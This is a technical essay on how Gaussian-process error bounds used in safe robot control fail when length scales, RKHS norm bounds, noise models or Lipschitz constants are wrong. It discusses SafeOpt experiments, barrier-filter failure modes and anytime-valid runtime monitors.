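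The evidence for a length scale can be weak. The likelihood of the two zero readings is only 1.26 times as high for a length scale of 1 m as for 0.2 m, but maximisation still selects the longer one. The likelihood keeps rising with the length scale, so an unrestricted search would end with a GP that predicts, with no uncertainty, that the whole floor is level.

### Noise that lasts and floors that change

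The GP formula assumes that the errors in the labels are independent, so for a hundred readings at one place, each with noise of 0.07 m/s, it gives a standard deviation of 0.007 m/s. If the errors come from gusts that each last for ten readings, the robot has in effect only ten independent readings, and the true standard deviation is 0.022 m/s. A margin of three computed standard deviations then covers only about one true standard deviation, and the error exceeds it about one time in six instead of one time in 700.

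A change in the dynamics can do more damage. Suppose the robot has taken 100 readings at one spot on a level floor. The floor then tilts and pushes the robot at 0.3 m/s, and ten new readings enter the GP. The mean rises only to 0.027 m/s while the standard deviation falls to 0.0067 m/s, so the true push is 41 standard deviations from the prediction. As before, disagreement between readings does not raise the variance. Discarding the old readings fixes this, because the ten new ones alone give 0.30 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.022 m/s, but the designer needs a way to detect that the floor has changed.

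### Why engineering knowledge does not give the norm

The frequentist bounds also need an upper bound $B$ on the function's norm. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues review the known expressions for this norm. Some build it up from the function's values at more and more points. For certain kernels, it is a weighted sum of squared coefficients or a weighted integral over frequencies. These formulas help with intuition, but they know of no realistic case in which an engineer could use one to turn prior knowledge into an upper bound. Their 2025 summary for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, stresses that the algorithm itself needs $B$ to run, so $B$ matters beyond the proof.

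A small calculation supports them. Let the push have the shape of a bump with a peak of 0.3 m/s and width $w$, the distance at which it has fallen to 61% of the peak. For the squared exponential kernel with $s = 0.3$ m/s and length scale $\ell$,

$$\|f\|^2 = \frac{w^2}{\ell\sqrt{2w^2-\ell^2}} \quad\text{if } w > \frac{\ell}{\sqrt2},$$

and the norm is infinite for narrower bumps. With $\ell = 0.2$ m this gives:

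| Width of the bump | Steepest change in the push, per metre | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 0.91 m/s | 1 |
| 15 cm | 1.21 m/s | 1.26 |
| 14.2 cm | 1.28 m/s | 2.36 |
| 14.1 cm | 1.29 m/s | infinite |

The pushes in the last two rows differ by less than 2 mm/s anywhere, so no realistic survey of the floor would separate them. For the same reason, a band that covers one almost covers the other. An infinite norm therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily making the band wrong. (Matérn kernels, a rougher family, have no such cliff, although narrow bumps raise their norms too.)

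The same calculation shows that a wrong length scale can invalidate the norm bound $B$. The 20 cm bump has norm 1 when $\ell = 0.2$ m but infinite norm when $\ell = 1$ m, so no finite $B$ is valid for the longer length scale.

Recent methods still take $B$ as given. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) needs it for a new error bound, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes it for the unknown dynamics, as did the 2025 bandit filter by Capone and colleagues. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that some prior knowledge is needed because nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the dynamics. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to prefer a norm bound to an assumption that engineers can check.

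### Experiments with invalid bounds

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues tested the effects of a wrong error bound on SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation algorithm that searches for a system's best setting while trying to avoid unsafe ones. Their experiments did not include robot dynamics or a barrier filter.

One test used a constant multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 data sets per function and 100 noisy samples per data set. It checked whether each function stayed inside the band, including at inputs well outside the interval that contained the samples. On average, the function left the band in 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the failures were concentrated on some functions.

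They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. For each function they set the safety threshold slightly below its average value, so that some inputs were safe and others were not. The theorem allowed a failure probability of 1%.

| Setting | Runs with a safety violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
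| Norm bound 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm bound 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

The theorem guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% for every error function whose norm is at most $B$. When the norm is underestimated by a factor of four, the average rate across the tested functions is still below 1%, but a particular robot has only one error function. If that function resembles the worst one in the test, more than one run in eight fails.

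A wrong length scale also caused violations. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that a GP with a length scale four times too long led to violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Using the wrong kernel family with the correct length scale made no visible difference to performance, though they give no violation rate for that test. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the kernel family.

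These rates do not apply to a barrier filter. SafeOpt fails as soon as one trial falls below the threshold. In a filter, an error outside the band does harm only if the robot visits that state, the error points towards the boundary, and the boundary is near. Even then, the barrier condition usually steers the robot back. But a filter relies on its bound thousands of times a minute, while these SafeOpt runs had 20 trials each. The experiments show that plausible mistakes in the settings can invalidate a bound, but they do not measure how often a filtered robot would leave its safe set.

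### A range of length scales

Capone, Lederer and Hirche replace the single fitted length scale with a range. The designer chooses a prior over length scales, updates it with the data using Bayes' rule, and picks a lower end $\ell'$ and an upper end $\ell''$ so that the range contains the true value with probability $1-\delta$. The GP's mean may use any length scale in the range, but its standard deviation uses $\ell'$ and therefore grows quickly away from the data.

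For one state variable, the theorem's multiplier is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell''}{\ell'}}\left(\beta_{\max} + \frac{2\|z\|}{\sigma_n}\right),$$

where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest multiplier needed for any single length scale in the range and $z$ contains the measurements. The last term allows for the difference between the means that different length scales produce. Suppose the robot has measured pushes of 0.3 and 0.2 m/s with noise of 0.07 m/s, the range runs from 0.2 to 1 m, and $\beta_{\max}=2$. The multiplier is then $2.24\times(2+10.3)\approx 27.5$. The authors let the designer use a smaller term if the means turn out to agree closely.

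The experiments scale the standard deviation by $\sqrt2$ for every method instead of using the theorem's multiplier. The table gives the share of test values outside the band for a GP with one fitted length scale, a fully Bayesian GP that averages over length scales, and the new method.

| Data | Training points | One fitted length scale | Fully Bayesian | Range of length scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
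| Sarcos robot arm, 21 inputs | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 21 inputs | 10,000 | 97% | not run | 1% |
| Boston house prices, 13 inputs | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 13 inputs | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |

The improvement on the robot arm is large, but its cause is less clear. The test compares the band for the underlying function with noisy measurements, so some of the misses may come from noise rather than a wrong length scale. That could explain why the standard GP did no better with 10,000 points than with 850. On the house-price data, the new method's miss rate nearly doubled as the dataset grew, so using a range of length scales does not always give a reliable band.

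The theorem still requires the true error to be a draw from a GP of the chosen kernel family, with a length scale drawn from the designer's prior. Nobody can verify this for one robot. With little data, the result also depends mostly on the prior. For the two zero readings, the likelihood changes only by a factor of about two between length scales of 5 cm and 2 m, so the lower end of the range is essentially the designer's guess.

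### Estimating the norm from samples

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, keep the norm and try to measure it. They sample the function on finer and finer grids and fit an interpolating curve to each set of samples. The curve's norm is easy to compute and never exceeds the norm of the function. For kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, the difference between the squared norms shrinks at a predictable rate, provided the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The first algorithm therefore fits

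$$\|s_d\|^2 \approx c - c'\,d^{\,b}$$

to the results, where $s_d$ is the curve for grid spacing $d$, and takes $\sqrt c$ as its estimate. A second algorithm adds up the expected future increases to estimate an upper bound.

On test functions with known norms, both algorithms were accurate. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ and one Matérn kernel, the first returned 21.190 and the second 21.288, while the true norm was 21.192. In one case the second algorithm returned 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880, although the paper states that it always gave an upper bound. This difference has no practical importance, but it shows that the algorithm does not guarantee an upper bound.

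The extrapolation can also miss a feature between the samples. The readings on either side of the ramp are both zero, so the interpolating curve has norm zero. Finer grids make such a miss less likely, but the extrapolation still relies on the assumption that the observed trend continues below the finest spacing. Wenzel and colleagues call the finite-sample algorithms "to some extent heuristic" for this reason.

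The method needs noise-free samples on a dense grid, from places where sampling is safe. Their control example meets these conditions because the target function is a predictive controller's control law, which a computer can evaluate anywhere without moving a machine. They estimated its norm and, on a grid of 10,000 points, found no error outside the resulting band. A robot's model error is harder to sample because the measurements are noisy and the robot has to drive to each point. A detailed simulator could supply the samples, but the estimated norm would then describe the model's error relative to the simulator rather than the real robot.

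### A limit on the slope

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues suggest replacing the norm with a Lipschitz constant $L$. In their algorithm, LoSBO, an earlier measurement $y$ makes a new input safe if

$$y - E - L\cdot\text{distance} \ \ge\ \text{threshold},$$

where $E$ bounds the measurement noise. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe input. The GP only decides which safe input looks most promising, so a wrong kernel costs performance but not safety. In the main comparison, LoSBO had no violations and failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs.

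The same idea gives a margin for a barrier filter. If the push changes by at most 1.3 m/s per metre, it cannot exceed 0.65 m/s at the line, which is 50 cm from the two zero readings. A margin of this size covers the ramp. With noise-free readings every 10 cm, the margin needed would fall to 0.065 m/s. Noise adds $E$ to the margin, and taking more readings at the same place does not reduce $E$.

An engineer can often judge a slope from physics or a detailed simulation, which makes $L$ easier to defend than $B$, but $L$ is still an assumption about places the robot has not measured. With $L = 0.5$ m/s per metre, the margin at the line would be 0.25 m/s and the ramp would exceed that margin. Dry friction has no finite $L$ in the usual model, because it jumps when a joint reverses direction. The experiments use an $L$ 10% above the value computed from the true function, so they don't test a wrong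 slope.

Lederer and colleagues also use a slope limit but keep the Bayesian prior. They constrain the likelihood maximisation so that typical draws from the GP are consistent with that limit, which guards against a length scale that is far too long. The true error must still be a draw from the resulting prior.

### Three ways for the filter to fail

When a bound is too small and the commands still work roughly as modelled, the robot makes a shallow breach. Its depth is at most the shortfall in the margin divided by the decay rate, so a slightly wrong bound causes a slightly deeper breach. Weak motors make it deeper. Suppose the wheels deliver a fraction $g$ of the commanded speed, the push is $p$ and the margin is $r$. The robot then settles at a depth of

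$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{p}{g} - r\right).$$

When a disturbance pushes the robot toward the safety boundary at 0.3 m/s and the controller allows a margin of 0.3 m/s, the robot stays at the boundary if its wheels work at full strength, but drifts 15 cm past it if they work at half strength.

If $g$ is negative, the correction pushes the robot the wrong way and the breach has no such limit. A car can face this after learning to steer only while driving forward, because the same steering angle turns it the other way when it reverses. Let the wall robot have $g = -0.5$ and a margin of 0.1 m/s, with no push. While the filter is correcting,

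$$\dot h = -0.5\,(-2h + 0.1) = h - 0.05 .$$

At the line, the robot moves towards the wall at only 5 cm/s. But the required correction grows with each centimetre past the line, and after three seconds the robot would be 95 cm past it. Enlarging the margin makes the robot move away from the line faster, as in the sign-error example for conformal calibration.

A third kind of failure occurs when the robot detects the error too late for any command to help. Suppose a torque-controlled robot approaches the line at 1 m/s. The model assumes the brakes deliver 5 m/s², enough to stop in 10 cm, but they actually deliver 2.5 m/s² and need 20 cm. If the robot starts braking 15 cm from the line, it crosses at 0.5 m/s whatever the filter does. In other cases a safe command exists, but the filter can't find it because its error bound has become too large. The outcome then depends on the fallback, as the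 collisions in the LBA-CBF comparison showed.

### What the robot can notice in time

The robot can check its bound while it drives by comparing the predicted and measured changes in $h$. If $Y$ is the amount by which the next value of $h$ falls below its prediction and $c$ is the filter's margin, then

$$h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{predicted}} - Y \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)h + c - Y .$$

The true barrier condition holds as long as $Y \le c$. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) calls a quantity like $Y$ the barrier loss and uses it to certify the margin.

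A loss above the margin is often an early warning, since the robot may still be well inside the safe set. The monitor in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) gives one verdict when a condition of the barrier certificate fails and another when the robot enters an unsafe state. A monitor that checks a change in $h$ must wait for the next observation, so it cannot stop the command that caused the first failure.

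On the ramp, the robot with the 1 m length scale has enough time to raise its margin before it reaches the line. It enters the ramp 20 cm before the line, where the filter allows an approach of 0.3 m/s, but the measured approach is 0.6 m/s. Over 0.2 s, the range sensor's noise amounts to 0.035 m/s, so an alarm threshold of 0.21 m/s is three standard deviations above the margin. The unmodelled push of 0.3 m/s almost always exceeds this threshold. The robot is still 10 cm from the line when the alarm triggers, and raising the margin to 0.3 m/s prevents the breach. If the ramp began only 5 cm before the line, the robot would reach the line just as the alarm triggered.

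Such a threshold eventually raises false alarms. If the true error is exactly at the margin, a false alarm occurs about every two and a half minutes. A betting score can limit the chance of a false alarm over a run of any length. For example, if the designer tolerates a miss, meaning a loss above the margin, in 5% of steps, the score starts at 1 and the monitor multiplies it by 5.75 after each miss and by 0.75 after every other step. If the chance of a miss never exceeds 5%, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

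Two misses at the start raise the score to 33 and trigger the alarm. But after 50 quiet steps, the score is so low that it takes ten misses in a row to trigger the alarm. With readings every 0.1 s, that takes one second, while the robot on the ramp crosses the line after 0.55 s. Smaller bets lower the score less during quiet periods but also raise it less after each miss. A simple threshold therefore protects better against sudden changes, and the betting score is better suited to errors that recur over many runs.

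Whether a monitor detects an invalid certificate also depends on the path the robot takes. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tested two betting monitors on certificates known to be invalid. In one system, the first monitor's alarm rate exceeded the chosen level from 78.4% of the sampled starting states, and the second monitor's from 23.8%. In another system, whose environment had changed, the second monitor's alarm rate at its most sensitive starting state was 100%, compared with 81.5% for the first. A monitor may raise no alarm only because the robot hasn't visited the place where the certificate fails.

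Corrections in the wrong direction are harder to detect beforehand. If a robot's wheels are reversed, a request that should drive it towards the wall moves it away instead. The mismatch is large but in the safe direction, so a monitor that reacts only when $h$ falls too fast misses it until the filter first intervenes. The monitor should therefore react to errors of either sign. Even that fails if the model was fitted to data from a single command, because such data cannot separate the gain from the push and may even give a gain of the wrong sign. Varying the command slightly while the robot is far from the boundary separates the two and reveals the gain's sign.

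Weak brakes likewise become apparent only when the robot brakes, and a brief hard stop on a clear stretch reveals them. At 1 m/s, a robot that needs 0.2 s to detect the problem and 20 cm to stop must begin the manoeuvre at least 40 cm before the line. The monitor also needs a sensor that does not share the model's error. If the wheels slip and the robot computes both predicted and measured motion from wheel speed, the two agree even though the robot is sliding.

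After an alarm, the robot can slow down, widen its margin, discard old data or hand over to a backup controller. If the commands may be acting in the wrong direction, the robot should stop relying on the filter instead of widening the margin. None of these responses restores the original guarantee, because a margin based on the last few errors does not bound the next one.

### The cost of a bound that is too large

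Doubling a bound because it might be too small can make the system overly cautious. In the SafeOpt experiment, doubling a correct norm bound raised the share of runs that never got started from 30% to 68%. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that an excessive Lipschitz constant also blocks exploration. On the level floor, the robot with the short length scale stopped 26 cm before the line instead of 5 cm.

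A large error bound can also keep the robot from collecting the data that would shrink the bound. Between the two measurements of 0.3 and 0.2 m/s, the standard deviation at the shortest length scale is 0.075 m/s, which the multiplier of 27.5 raises to a margin of 2.06 m/s. Half a metre from the wall, the filter would require the robot to retreat at 1.33 m/s. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s, the filter has no feasible command there, even if the floor is harmless.

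Better noise assumptions can reduce the margin while keeping the guarantee. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds in a simulated control task whose safety constraint has the form of a discrete barrier condition. The noise is bounded, and each bound allows a 0.1% probability of failure. One of them, by Abbasi-Yadkori, is slightly tighter in theory than the 2021 formula of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, and nearly equal to it in most practical cases. The controller had its lowest success rate with the Abbasi-Yadkori bound, so a controller can do badly even when its error bound is valid.
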